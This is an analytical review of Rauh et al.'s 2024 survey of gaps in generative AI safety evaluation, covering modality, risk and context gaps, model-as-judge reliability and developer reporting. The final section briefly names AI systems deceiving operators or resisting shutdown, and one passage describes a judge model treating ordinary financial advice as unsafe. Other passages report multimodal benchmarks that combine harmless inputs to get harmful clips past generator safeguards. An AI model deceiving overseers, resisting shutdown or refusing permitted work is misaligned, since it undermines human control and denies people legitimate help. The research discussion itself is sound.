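# Rauh et al., "Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI" (2024)

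## What the paper surveyed and how

Generative AI systems produce new text, images, audio or video, whereas most earlier machine learning sorted or scored existing material. Generated material can mislead or demean people, expose private data or make fraud easier. Researchers and companies try to measure such harm with safety evaluations. In *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024) collected and sorted more than 200 of these evaluations to find out what they covered and what they missed.

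The modality gap is that few safety evaluations exist for anything but text (a modality is the form of a system's input or output, such as text, image, audio, video or a combination). The risk gap (the abstract's "risk coverage gap") is that several known risks have few or no evaluations. The context gap is that most evaluations cover only the AI system itself, and few cover the people who use it or the society around it.

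All sixteen authors worked at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. They published the paper in October 2024 in the proceedings of the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society, held that month in San Jose, California. They stopped collecting data on 15 December 2023, so the counts describe the field as it was about three years ago.

### What counts as a safety evaluation

A safety evaluation measures the harm that an AI system might cause, or has already caused, to individuals, groups or society. A list of possible harms is not enough, because it does not show how likely or severe each one is, or which groups bear most of it.

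Rauh and colleagues use "safety" broadly, to mean "the absence or successful mitigation of danger or harm". Safety evaluations in this sense include tests for gender stereotypes in generated pictures and estimates of a model's carbon emissions. Some AI researchers reserve the word "safety" for preventing catastrophes from very capable systems.

Evaluations can be exploratory or directed. In an exploratory evaluation, someone probes a system without a fixed question to see what it does. A directed evaluation starts from one harm. The evaluator picks a target, such as social bias, and operationalises it, which means turning it into something measurable, such as how often a model associates an occupation with one gender. The evaluator then takes the measurement and judges the result against a standard such as "fair" or "safe enough". Exploratory work often supplies the targets for directed evaluations.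 A tester finds an unexpected failure, and someone then builds a proper test for it. Rauh et al. stress that the choice of target and the choice of standard are value judgements, however technical the steps in between look.

Rauh et al. also take what they call a sociotechnical approach, which means treating an AI system together with the people and institutions that use it. The survey's finding of a context gap depends on this assumption. Someone who thought a model's outputs were enough to determine whether it was safe would find the field's focus on outputs sensible and see no gap.

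### How the authors searched

Rauh et al. began with a keyword search of Google Scholar and Web of Science, two large indexes of academic literature, and the websites of major AI policy organisations. Their queries used words for the risks they had in mind, the names of well-known generative models and eight general terms, including "audit", "social impact" and "human-computer interaction".

Next they read the system cards and technical documentation of the same models. A system card is a developer's description of a model and the tests the developer ran. Then they ran a reverse citation search, looking up works that cite the ones they already had. Finally, they invited machine-learning researchers to submit evaluations through an online form and checked the submissions against what they had.

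The list of models probably affected the results. It has nineteen entries, including OpenAI's GPT and DALL-E families, Meta's Llama and Anthropic's Claude, and eight come from Google or DeepMind. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, two of the most popular image generators of 2023, are absent, and nothing on the list generates video. Searches on the risks themselves could still find tests of those systems, and the paper cites several studies of image generators. The omission is therefore little reason to dismiss the modality gap, but the exact number of image evaluations is best read as a minimum. The main text also doesn't state how many publications each route produced or how many were rejected, so it is hard to tell how much the open form, for instance, added to the keyword search.

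To enter the survey, a publication had to meet three criteria:

- It was an academic paper or online report from between 1 January 2018 and 15 December 2023.
- It constituted an evaluation, meaning either a set of model inputs with a metric, or the application of a method such as a user study or red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave).
- It gave results from applying that evaluation to a generative AI system.

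The last criterion is stricter than it looks. For example, datasets for detecting hate speech in online videos already existed, but Rauh et al. left them out because they knew of no one who had applied them to a generative system. The survey also omits tests that companies ran but never published, so it measures published practice rather than all the tests that somebody could have used.

### How they labelled what they found

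Rauh et al. released the evaluations they collected as a public list, the repository, and labelled each one. One label gives the risk area. The six areas merge categories from earlier work on the harms of AI, and the paper does not present them as a new contribution. The definitions and examples below are condensed from the paper.

| Risk area | Harm in view | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Representation and toxicity | Misrepresentation of groups; hateful or abusive output | A request for "a house of worship" yields only Christian churches |
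| Misinformation | False or misleading content, and its spread | A generated image of an explosion at the Pentagon fools news outlets and briefly moves the US stock market |
| Information and safety | Exposure of private or hazardous information | A model leaks private images from its training data |
| Malicious use | Cheaper means for people who intend harm | Deepfake images at low cost and large scale |
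| Human autonomy and integrity | Loss of agency; exploitation of psychological vulnerability | A person comes to trust an AI system, whose replies then nudge them into unsafe behaviour |
| Socioeconomic and environmental | Greater inequality; damage to society, the economy or nature | Companies underpay the people who annotate data at scale |

A further label records how much context an evaluation takes into account. The scheme comes from a preprint of the previous year, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, and has three layers:

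- The capability layer holds evaluations of an AI system or its parts in isolation, mostly of its outputs but also of training data and filters.
- The human interaction layer holds evaluations of what happens to people who use the system or meet its output.
- The systemic impact layer holds evaluations of effects on society, the economy or the natural environment.

The boundaries between the layers are not sharply defined, as Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge. When testers try to get dangerous instructions out of a chatbot, they are evaluating its capabilities, but if researchers also record how much difficulty the testers had, the test covers human interaction too. Similarly, energy use measured on the model belongs to the capability layer, while a data centre's effect on local water supplies is systemic. Some labels therefore depended on judgement, and the main text gives no figure for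 how often two labellers agreed.

The preprint lists human annotation, adversarial testing and benchmarks (fixed sets of inputs with a scoring rule) as the usual methods at the capability layer. For the human interaction layer, it lists behavioural experiments, user research and monitoring of real use. For systemic impact, it lists pilot studies, staged releases, impact assessments, forecasts and simulations.

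Rauh and colleagues label the modality of each evaluation separately from that of the model it tests. When a text-only toxicity test is run on a model that also handles images, the evaluation is labelled as text and the model as multimodal. With a single label, such a test would make multimodal models look better covered than they are. Some evaluations, such as studies of emissions or the labour market, have no obvious modality, so Rauh and colleagues classify them by the AI system's output. A study of how language models affect employment would then count as text, though it tests no text, and this rule may explain part of text's lead in the survey.

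For example, Cho, Zala and Bansal published a benchmark in 2023 that tests text-to-image models for bias by gender and skin tone. Under the survey's rules, its risk area is representation and toxicity, and its method is benchmarking. It belongs to the capability layer because it scores the images and does not study how people respond to them. The evaluation's modality is image, and the model takes text as input and produces images as output.

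### What changed from the 2023 preprint

The preprint by Weidinger and colleagues contains a first version of the survey. People sometimes cite the two versions interchangeably, but they differ in ways that affect the numbers. The preprint's collection ended on 10 October 2023, about two months earlier than the 2024 paper's. More importantly, its thirteen authors and their reviewers pooled the evaluations "known to this group" instead of searching systematically. They coded each evaluation by output modality only, and listed the neglect of input modality among their limitations. The 2024 paper partly addresses this limitation with separate labels for evaluation and model. Ramona Comanescu, Canfer Akbulut and Tom Stepleton joined as authors for the later version.

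The systematic search changed the counts less than one might expect. Evaluations of representation harms rose from 83 to 95, while the totals for audio and video stayed at four and zero. A gap that appears in both a convenience sample and a systematic search is less likely to be an accident of sampling. This is not conclusive, because largely the same people carried out both exercises and could have had the same blind spots each time.

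The preprint lists information and safety harms among the three worst-covered risk areas; the 2024 paper lists malicious use in their place. The definition of the human autonomy area also became narrower. In 2023 it included AI systems "circumventing meaningful human control". The 2024 version drops that phrase and refers instead to self-determination and psychological vulnerability. The survey's stated scope still includes risks from dangerous capabilities, but no line of its six-area table now mentions loss of control over an AI system, so the table can't show whether evaluations of that risk are lacking.

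The preprint's numbered list of gaps contains an editing slip. The descriptions of the context and multimodal gaps are swapped, so each appears under the other's heading. The paragraphs after the list describe both gaps correctly, as does DeepMind's announcement of the preprint, *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI* (Weidinger and Isaac, 2023).

### How well the method holds up

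Rauh and colleagues acknowledge most of the weaknesses. They searched only for publications in English and concede that they may have missed evaluations as a result. Anyone can submit missing evaluations for later versions of the repository through the public form. If people use it, the repository will become more complete, but the percentages already published will stay the same. The search also probably missed some kinds of evaluation more than others. Machine-learning researchers in many countries publish their benchmarks in English, while a field study of how a chatbot affects patients or pupils is more likely to appear in the local language. If so, the restriction to English exaggerates the context gap more than the other two.

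Rauh et al. did not check the quality of the entries, including whether the original researchers collected data from people ethically. They warn that listing an evaluation does not mean endorsing it, and that using the listed evaluations indiscriminately could cause harm. Omitting quality control is defensible in a survey of what exists, since judging the validity of 200 evaluations would be a much larger project, but it limits what the counts can show. Ten tests of a risk may all be poor, and Rauh et al. accept that the number of evaluations cannot by itself establish that an area is well covered.

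These two weaknesses have opposite effects. Evaluations that the search missed make the gaps look wider than they were, while evaluations in the repository that do not measure their intended target make the gaps look narrower. Nobody has estimated the size of either error, so small differences between categories deserve little weight. An almost empty category is stronger evidence of a gap, because a handful of missed papers would not fill it.

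In a statement on their own position, the authors write that they come from Western industrialised countries, with most born in Europe or the United States, and that this may have shaped how they read the literature and where they set the survey's limits. To guard against this, they agreed on a scope, set explicit inclusion criteria and held several rounds of peer review. They also call on teams with other perspectives to repeat the survey, which is probably the only real remedy, because reviewers with the same background would tend to overlook the same things.

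The statement does not discuss the authors' shared employer. This omission seems important because DeepMind and Google build many of the systems in question, so the authors were in effect assessing their own company's published tests along with others'. The findings do not read like a defence of the industry. The paper attributes part of the context gap to developers' habit of announcing models with safety evaluations that are mainly capability tests, and its examples include two of DeepMind's and Google's own model reports. Still, people inside one company chose the nineteen models and decided to count only published evaluations, and an outside team might have chosen differently.

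The survey's age is the limitation that has grown most. Rauh et al. called their map a snapshot of a fast-moving field and hoped that the repository might become "a living resource" that evaluation developers would keep up to date. There is little sign that this has happened. The Allen Institute for AI's catalogue *24 Risk & Harms Evaluation Resources for Foundation Models* lists a safety evaluation repository "as of late 2023" that is very likely this one. DeepMind's announcement notes only one revision, made in November 2023 to the colours of two charts. dblp's bibliography page *Maribeth Rauh*, last updated in November 2025, lists no later edition of the survey. It is unclear whether anyone has added to the repository's list.

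## Too few tests for images, audio and video

Rauh and colleagues found four published safety evaluations of audio output and none of video. Evaluations of images, with or without text, were also scarce. The best overall figure comes from the 2023 preprint, in which Weidinger and colleagues reported that 75% of evaluations were aimed at text output. Of the preprint's 83 evaluations of representation harms, 60 covered only text.

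The count of zero tests for video is partly due to the inclusion rule, which excluded existing datasets of hateful videos. Some materials for a test therefore already existed. For instance, a developer could have run a hate-video detector on a generator's clips, though it is unclear how well this would have worked, because such detectors were trained on videos that people had posted online.

### Why text came first

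Convincing voice and music generators already existed in 2023, so a lack of working systems cannot explain the gap in audio tests. Rauh et al. attribute the gap partly to how quickly language models reached a mass public, which led more researchers to study their risks. On this account, the spread of tests reflects which systems people could easily use and is a poor guide to where harm is likely.

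"Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI" uses speech as an example. Training recordings probably contain more of some voices and dialects than others, so a speech generator may produce better output in the common dialects. Similarly, speech recognition software makes more mistakes with some dialects than with others. No tool existed for measuring this harm in generated speech, although nobody had shown the harm to be unlikely.

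The argument is weaker for video. Rauh et al. describe the video systems of the time only as steadily improving, so the shortage of video tests may partly reflect a lag behind the technology. But they also cite studies in which people remembered images better than text and found misinformation more convincing in audiovisual form. These findings are a reason to expect at least as much harm from images, audio and video as from text.

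### Harm from harmless parts

Text tests are hard to carry over to other media because harm often depends on how the parts of an output combine. The caption "these smell bad" is harmless beside a picture of a skunk but may be harassment beside a picture of a group of people, because the picture determines what "these" refers to. A text filter would pass the caption both times, and an image filter would pass both pictures, since neither is offensive by itself. Combining the two results would therefore give both pairs the same score. A test has to assess the caption and picture together to tell the insult from the harmless remark.

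Harmless audio and video can also become harmful when combined. Footage of a routine military exercise and a fictional account of an invasion are each harmless, but laying the account over the footage creates a false news report.

Images also have to show details that text can leave out. A chatbot can mention "a wedding" without saying whose customs the couple follow, but an image generator has to draw particular clothes in a particular setting. A model that seems even-handed in text could therefore favour one culture in every picture, and a text test would not detect this.

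### Reusing text tests

Rauh et al. suggest two quick ways to widen coverage and discuss the drawbacks of both at length. The first is repurposing, or adapting an existing test to a new use. Developers already do this often. OpenAI modified a 2019 test of sentiment bias for GPT-3, DeepMind ran the same analysis on its Gopher model with more prompts, and Google then used the Gopher prompts to study PaLM 2's toxicity in several languages.

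The history of two benchmarks from 2018, Winogender and WinoBias, shows how this can go wrong. Their creators built them to test coreference resolution, the task of working out whom a pronoun refers to. In "The mechanic called the customer because she had finished the repair," "she" is the mechanic. A program that finds the right person when the pronoun is "he" but not when it is "she" is relying on a stereotype about mechanics. A narrow test based on gender and occupation suited this task.

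Developers of large language models then adopted the benchmarks as general tests of social bias, since they measure how strongly a model links gender with occupation. The same framework inspired the bias probes in OpenAI's system card for DALL-E 2, an image generator. Researchers later wrote new bias tests for image models but still measured bias through gender and occupation, as about a quarter of the survey's representation tests do. An image model could do well on all of these tests and still produce images that demean people for their religion or a disability.

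Rauh et al. recommend documenting how evaluations spread from one use to another. That would help with the early steps of this history, but probably not with the last one, where people reused only the narrow idea of bias, not a dataset. Their suggestion to treat an old test as a starting point seems more useful there. It means asking what the test was for, how the new setting differs and what the test leaves out. Otherwise a repurposed test may produce invalid results and a false sense of security.

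### Turning sound and pictures into text

The other quick method is transcription, which converts the output so that evaluators can use an existing test unchanged. Speech recognition software turns speech into text, or a captioning model describes an image, and evaluators apply a text test to the result. They can also split video into still images for an image test.

Transcribing speech loses some information. A transcript of "well done" reads as praise even if the speaker was being sarcastic. Cloned voices are a harder case, because the harm may lie entirely in whose voice it is. If a system imitates a real person's voice to make them appear to endorse a product, the transcript reads like an ordinary advertisement and doesn't show whose voice was used.

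The conversion can also add errors of its own. Rauh et al. give the example of a captioning model that tends to label people on motorcycles as male. Suppose that an image generator draws 50 men and 50 women on motorcycles, and that the captioning model gets every man right but calls 20 of the women men. The captions then describe 70 men and 30 women, and the text test reports a bias that the images do not have. If the developer adjusted the generator until the captions came out even, it would be drawing about 83 women in every 100 pictures. (The numbers are invented, but any captioning model with a lopsided error rate has this effect.)

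Newer work helps clarify when transcripts are good enough. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested speech-input models on 22 tasks in English and Chinese. When the harm was in the words, models refused spoken requests about as often as written ones. They did much worse when only the voice or background sound signalled a risk, as when a child asks how to replace a ceiling light bulb. Leading models could usually tell that the speaker was a child when asked directly, and they responded suitably when the text stated it. But when only the voice revealed it, they often gave the ordinary answer, a failure that a text test would have missed.

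Using a model that processes audio instead of relying on a transcript does not reliably solve the problem either. In *LALM-as-a-Judge*, Ivry and Watanabe (2026) made 24,000 spoken dialogues, each with one unsafe turn, and had models score them from the transcript, the audio or both. Adding audio helped some models and interfered with others. However, GPT-4o wrote the unsafe turns as text, so most of the harm was probably visible in the transcript. Audio might matter more when the harm is in the tone.

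Scoring only the words of a spoken reply is still common. *ParaS2S* (2025) lists four spoken-dialogue benchmarks that vary how the user speaks but score only the text of the reply. *ParaS2S* and *SpeechParaling-Bench* (2026), which calls transcriptions "distortion-prone", score the output speech itself, but they measure how well a model handles tone and speaking style, not safety.

### Images and video since 2023

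Tests of image models are now routine enough to appear in broad comparisons. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro...* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, January 2026) covers seven models. Five are chat models, which it tests on text alone and on text with images. The other two, Google's Nano Banana Pro and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5, are image generators. The report includes no tests of audio or video.

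For text with images, Ma and colleagues ran 4,852 prompts from four benchmarks and counted a reply as safe if the model refused or wrote something harmless. One benchmark, SIUO, has 167 cases in which the text and image are each harmless but together can lead to an unsafe answer. The five models' rates of safe replies ranged from 87% to 98% on SIUO and from 55% to 89% on a benchmark of internet memes. Ma and colleagues conclude that models handle combinations of harmless parts comparatively well.

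This conclusion seems too generous. Memes combine a picture and a caption, much like the skunk example, and the models did worse on them. The scoring could also miss replies that are harmful only in view of the picture, because Ma and colleagues used Qwen3Guard, a safety classifier that reads only text.

The image generators did poorly on 315 explicitly toxic prompts. Nano Banana Pro refused or produced a safe image 52% of the time, and Seedream 4.5 40% of the time. (The summary gives 60% and 48%, with no explanation for the difference.) The chat models averaged between 67% and 92% on text benchmarks, but the prompts and scoring methods differed, so this is only a rough sign that image safety lags behind text safety.

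The count of safety tests for video is no longer zero. *Multi2AV-Safety* (Jiang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compares its own benchmark with eleven earlier ones for image and video generators. Seven of the eleven cover video output, and the oldest of these date from 2024. One of the seven, *SafeGen-Bench* (2026), tests five models that make video from an image and a text prompt. None of the eleven covers sound.

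Multi2AV-Safety, first posted in August 2026, tests systems that generate video with sound. Such systems can accept text, images, audio and video as input, and the benchmark's 11,024 harmful requests cover all eleven possible combinations of two or more of these input types. In 1,450 of the requests, every input is harmless by itself and the harm appears only when the system combines them. In the skunk case, the combination is in the output instead, but separate checks miss the harm in the same way.

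Jiang and colleagues ran the requests on three open generators and on Seedance 2.0, a commercial service with its own safeguards. For requests whose inputs were each harmless on their own, the table shows the share that produced the intended harmful clip.

| Inputs combined | Requests | LTX-2 | MiniMax-H3 | daVinci-MagiHuman | Seedance 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1,200 | 85.7% | 61.9% | 67.0% | 24.3% |
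| Three | 200 | 77.5% | 66.0% | 76.0% | 44.5% |
| Four | 50 | 60.0% | 70.0% | Not tested | 74.0% |

(MiniMax-H3 and daVinci-MagiHuman did not run every combination of two or three inputs.)

With two inputs, Seedance produced far fewer harmful clips than the open models, but with four it produced the most. The four-input figure is imprecise because it comes from only 50 requests, but a rise from 24% to 74% is too large to be chance. A likely reason is that safeguards become worse at detecting harm as the input gets more complicated. In a separate experiment, Jiang and colleagues kept one harmful input fixed and added harmless ones. The detection rates of two models that screen requests fell from 79% to 60% and from 73% to 56%.

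Jiang and colleagues designed every request to produce harmful clips, so the percentages don't show how often ordinary users would see them. The five harm categories also leave out impersonation, and misinformation has no category of its own.

Scoring was also difficult. All three AI judges agreed on only 62% of the outputs, and they sometimes missed harm that arose from sound and picture together. Jiang and colleagues therefore had three experts label all 32,592 outputs, and all three agreed on 96%. Few developers will pay for that with every new model. For video with sound, reliable ways to score the results may now be scarcer than test prompts.

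### Generated speech and accents

Audio safety research now also covers more than the words spoken. *AudioGuard* (2026) introduces a benchmark based on the view that audio safety is more than "unsafe text spoken aloud". The risks it lists include impersonation with cloned voices and sexual content in a child's voice, which may not be apparent from a transcript.

In *It's not a representation of me*, Michel, Kaur and colleagues (2025) directly tested the harm that Rauh et al. used as their example, unequal treatment of voices and dialects. They generated 58 English voices with Speechify and ElevenLabs, two commercial services that label their voices by accent. They played each of 307 listeners voices labelled with the listener's own accent, without telling them so, and asked them to name the accent and rate the voice. They excluded 57 people who failed an attention check or whose own accent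 did not match the voices, which left 250.

With ElevenLabs, listeners agreed with the accent label for 100% of American voices and 82% of British ones, but for only 12% of Indian voices, 10% of African ones and none of the Australian ones. Most listeners thought the speakers in those last three groups were American or British. Speechify did better, with agreement between 67% and 98%.

Rauh et al. expected lower voice quality in less common dialects, but quality ratings did not differ significantly by accent. The similar ratings are misleading because many of the voices had lost the accent they were supposed to have. A test that measured only quality would have found no bias, even though the service gave most Indian and African listeners someone else's accent.

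The study covers five broad accents of one language, in services as they were in 2024. An accent is only the pronunciation part of a dialect. The closest thing to a repeatable test for whole dialects is in *Voxlect* (2025), which generated speech in five Chinese dialects from ten text prompts. Native speakers rated Cantonese the most convincing and Tianjin dialect the least, and an automatic classifier closely matched their ratings. If larger samples show the same match, developers could check many dialects without recruiting listeners for each one. Other accent research, such as *VIBE* (2026), examines how models answer people who speak with an accent rather than how the models themselves speak.

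When a test needs human listeners, the choice of listeners can affect the result. *CodecMOS-Accent* (2026) reports that listeners gave higher scores for speaker and accent similarity to speakers who shared their accent, even with recordings of real people. A panel drawn mostly from one country could therefore find a difference between accents that comes from the listeners rather than the generated speech.

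## Risks with few or no tests

Three of the survey's six risk areas had the fewest evaluations: human autonomy and integrity, malicious use, and socioeconomic and environmental harms. In 2023, developers had many tests for abusive language but few ways to check whether a chatbot made users dependent on it or made fraud easier.

A high number of tests for a risk does not prove good coverage, because they may all cover the same small part of it. Rauh and colleagues consider a count of zero more informative. If nobody has published a test for a given risk in a given modality, developers have no ready-made way to check for it. The harm then often goes unassessed, or the result goes unreported.

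The conclusion about zeros is a little too strong, because a suitable method may exist that no one has applied to a generative system, as with the hate-video datasets. But adapting a method takes work, and a developer about to release a model may not have time to do it.

### Many tests of the same bias

Of the survey's 95 evaluations of representation and toxicity, 23% measure bias through links between occupation and gender, treating gender as either male or female. In the preprint, Weidinger and colleagues gave the share as 17% of 83 evaluations.

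According to the footnotes, the number of such tests rose from 14 to 21. (21 of 95 is 22%, so the printed 23% is slightly off.) In both versions, only six of them covered only gender and occupation, so the whole net increase came from tests that also covered other groups or stereotypes. The rise therefore does not mean that the field was becoming narrower.

Several bias benchmarks covered only binary gender or skin colour. Disability, age, religion, nationality and social class received little attention, although Rauh and colleagues cite two recent tests with a wider range.

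A test can also count towards the total without measuring the risk it is meant to measure. Weidinger and colleagues describe a benchmark that measured stereotyping by how strongly a model associated certain pairs of words. Some pairs reflected harmful stereotypes, but the pair "Norwegian" and "salmon" did not.

### Choosing what to measure

Rauh and colleagues argue that the focus on gender and occupation shows that evaluation is never neutral. Anyone who measures social bias this way chooses which people and harms the test covers, perhaps without noticing. Later developers inherit that choice when they reuse the test, as happened with Winogender.

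Deciding which results are good enough is a value judgement too. Weidinger and colleagues compare a news application with a creative writing tool. The same rate of false statements might be acceptable in the writing tool but not in the news application, and more measurement would not settle where the limit should be. Both papers call for expert groups, democratic institutions or public deliberation to set such limits, with a central role for the people the system may affect.

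This argument is convincing, but some choices are still less defensible than others. The salmon item, for example, was a mistake whatever one's values. A developer also can't use the argument to decide which of the empty categories to fill first.

Filling these gaps can also burden the people the tests are meant to protect. To find out whether a system works worse for gay users, an evaluator has to know which users are gay, and recording that may put them at risk. Sorting people into fixed categories can misrepresent their ethnicity or gender identity, which may be fluid or contested. Taking part also takes time, and some communities would rather not be included, particularly if inclusion means surveillance.

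These problems mostly affect tests that collect data about real people. Testing what a model writes about Muslims, for instance, requires no records of individual Muslims, so the burden on the groups studied does little to explain why there are so few tests on religion.

### Using models to write and judge tests

Rauh and colleagues suggest model-driven evaluation, which uses one AI model to test another, as a way to cover more risks quickly. A language model can write prompts meant to provoke harmful replies. A model can also label each reply as harmful or harmless according to a written definition.

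Automated judging is faster and cheaper than paying people to judge outputs, and it spares them from reading disturbing material. When a new kind of misuse appears, the evaluator can also rewrite the judge's instructions instead of collecting thousands of new human labels. Weidinger and colleagues add that automation could help evaluators cover the many combinations of risk and modality.

The method is least useful for some of the risks that most need tests. Rauh and colleagues acknowledge that it works best when the harm is in the output, but dependence on a chatbot develops in a person over weeks or months, and inequality across an economy. A judge that reads transcripts can at most spot warning signs, such as a reply that discourages a lonely user from seeing friends. Of the three neglected areas, malicious use probably benefits most, because a judge can often detect from a reply whether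 the model helped with a scam.

Test results can also be hard to reproduce, because companies update the models they host and even an unchanged model can give different answers to the same question. Keeping a fixed copy of a model with downloadable weights solves the first problem, but not every evaluator can run one.

Finally, a model used as a judge may share the blind spots of the model it judges. Rauh and colleagues worry about this mainly when both come from the same base model. They recommend checking model-driven results against human judgement or established tests.

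### How well model judges agree with people

Researchers have since made many such checks, and some results are good. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable behaviour in AI models, six people each labelled whether 30 replies violated a given rule. The model judge agreed with them 86.7% of the time, nearly as often as pairs of people who had labelled the same replies agreed with each other (88.9%).

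Percentages like these can mislead when one answer is much more common than the other. If 95% of replies are safe, a judge that labels everything "safe" will be right 95% of the time and catch nothing. Researchers therefore also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The judge that labels everything "safe" has a kappa of 0. In the *EUDAIMONIA* check, chance agreement was about 54%, which gives a kappa of 0.71 for the judge, compared with 0.76 between people.

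The correction often makes a large difference. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) covers 21 judge models and 541,000 judgements, and raw agreement was 33 to 41 percentage points higher than corrected agreement for every model. Some judges also moved by as many as 14 places in the ranking between benchmarks, so a developer can't assume that a judge that did well on one task will do well on another.

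Model judges are now used to evaluate more than text-only systems. *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025) tests models that take in sound and pictures, and grades their replies by a majority vote of five model judges. On a sample of 500 replies, the vote matched the human majority 92.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.82.

Judges do much worse when someone is trying to break the tested model's safeguards. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that in these cases they were, on average, only slightly better than chance.

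LLM judges also have trouble where people might reasonably disagree about what is safe. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues had six models judge replies about violence and similar harms, and replies giving advice in regulated fields such as finance. The judges were more consistent on violence. On the regulated topics, Claude Haiku 4.5 called most replies unsafe on the grounds that an AI model shouldn't give such advice at all, while the other judges were far more lenient. GPT-4o mini, which had written all the replies, gave every reply on the regulated topics the same verdict in all six languages, evidently "safe".

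Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared the judges only with each other, so the experiment can't show which of them was right. The judges were also small or older models, and newer ones may be more consistent. But the disagreement over financial advice looks more like a difference in values than a lack of ability, and a better model would not necessarily remove it.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested how much using several judges from different companies helps to avoid shared blind spots. Nine models from seven families judged whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs supported the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and their majority answer counted as correct.

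The models tended to make the same mistakes. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, where independent judges would have produced fewer than one such case. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula turns this into a number of independent votes:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

With this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. Nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time.

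The task was not a safety test, and Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed, so some of the "mistakes" may be defensible answers. Even so, the result suggests the warning about models with the same base was too narrow, since these judges came from seven families. A common origin does seem to make the problem worse. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same provider or family, because they accepted wrong answers they would also have given.

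Agreement among model judges is therefore weak evidence that they are right, so humans still need to check their judgments. This check can be small. The one in *EUDAIMONIA* used only 180 human labels, although a sample of that size would miss rare errors.

### Tests that developers don't report

Even when tests exist, developers may not run them or publish the results. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources, mostly from outside researchers. They looked for evaluations of seven topics, including bias, privacy, environmental costs and the working conditions of data labellers and content moderators. A topic scored 0 if the report did not mention an evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little explanation and 3 for enough detail to understand the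 result.

Developers averaged 0.77 and third parties 2.64. The comparison is somewhat unfair to developers, who got a zero for every topic they left out. Reuel and colleagues found the third-party papers by searching for evaluations of each topic, so a paper that covered none of the topics would not have been in the sample. The developers' average is still strikingly low.

The average score for reporting on environmental impact fell from 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for those released in the third quarter of 2025. The average for bias declined less steadily. It fell from 1.5 in early 2023 to 0.23 in the third quarter of 2024, then rose to 1.09 a year later. Changes in which companies released models could explain some of these trends, but not all of them. Meta, for example, reported bias tests in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its most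 recent one.

Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models. One said of bias that, in the current political climate, "it's something we downplay". Another called the environment "a touchy subject" on which companies stay silent to avoid looking bad. Companies tend to run evaluations when these help sell the product, affect business figures or satisfy a regulator. They give more attention to offensive content because they fear for their reputation and find such content easier to define.

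Some of the reasons for these gaps were practical. Interviewees said that many topics lacked good methods and people to do the work. Estimating environmental impact requires knowing where a data centre is, and some computing providers won't disclose this. Outside researchers can test a public model for bias, but only the developer knows how much energy the training took or what the data labellers earned. Just 8% of developers' reports included anything about labour.

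These findings suggest that a lack of tests does not fully explain why harms go unmeasured. Many tests for bias existed by 2023, and several developers had published detailed environmental figures in 2022. Reporting on both declined even though methods were available.

However, these scores can't be used to confirm or update the survey's counts, because Rauh and colleagues counted tests, while Reuel and colleagues scored how fully organisations reported results. If every developer published full results from the same bias benchmark, the scores would rise even if no one had created a new test. The scores also reflect the detail of the reporting rather than the quality of the test, so a bad test that is carefully described gets a 3. The seven topics leave out malicious use and most harms to human autonomy, two of the three most neglected areas in the survey.

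### Looking for known problems

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 benchmarks and asked whether they could reveal anything unexpected. They sorted the benchmarks by how well people already understood the risk:

| What the benchmark looks for | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Known risks with predefined triggers, such as a fixed list of harmful requests | 170 |
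| New forms of anticipated risks, for example through automated variation of attacks | 33 |
| Problems documented elsewhere in machine learning but seldom treated as safety risks | 5 |
| Failures that nobody had anticipated | 2 |

The last number is bound to be small because it is hard to write a test for something nobody has thought of. It is more useful to compare the 170 benchmarks with fixed triggers to the 33 that search for new triggers. One of the two benchmarks in the last row used a language model to write its tests, which is some evidence that model-driven evaluation can find new problems.

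These numbers aren't comparable with the survey's either, because Yu and colleagues included only benchmarks, whereas Rauh and colleagues also counted methods such as user studies and red teaming. The two reviews also categorize their material differently. For example, a fixed set of prompts that tests whether a chatbot manipulates people would help fill one of the areas where the survey found the fewest evaluations, but in the table above it would count as one more benchmark for a known risk.

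Neither kind of count shows which missing tests matter most. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 84.8% of requests for sexual content. But self-harm came up in 0.05% of real queries and sexual content in 5.93%. By this formula, the model would fail to refuse a self-harm request about once in 90,000 queries and a sexual one about once in 110. (The paper prints a lower rate for sexual content, which does not follow from its own figures.)

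One bad reply about self-harm may do far more damage than many sexual replies, so severity matters as well as frequency. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels.

### AI systems that act against their operators

Researchers who study the most advanced ("frontier") models have a different complaint about the survey: none of its six risk areas covers an AI system that acts against the people running it, for instance by deceiving them or resisting shutdown. The 2024 paper dropped the phrase about circumventing human control from the definition of autonomy harms, but restoring it would not have filled this gap, because the preprint's detailed list for this area has no entry for loss of control. The list divides the area into misuse of a person's identity, manipulation, overreliance and exploitation of people's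 work.

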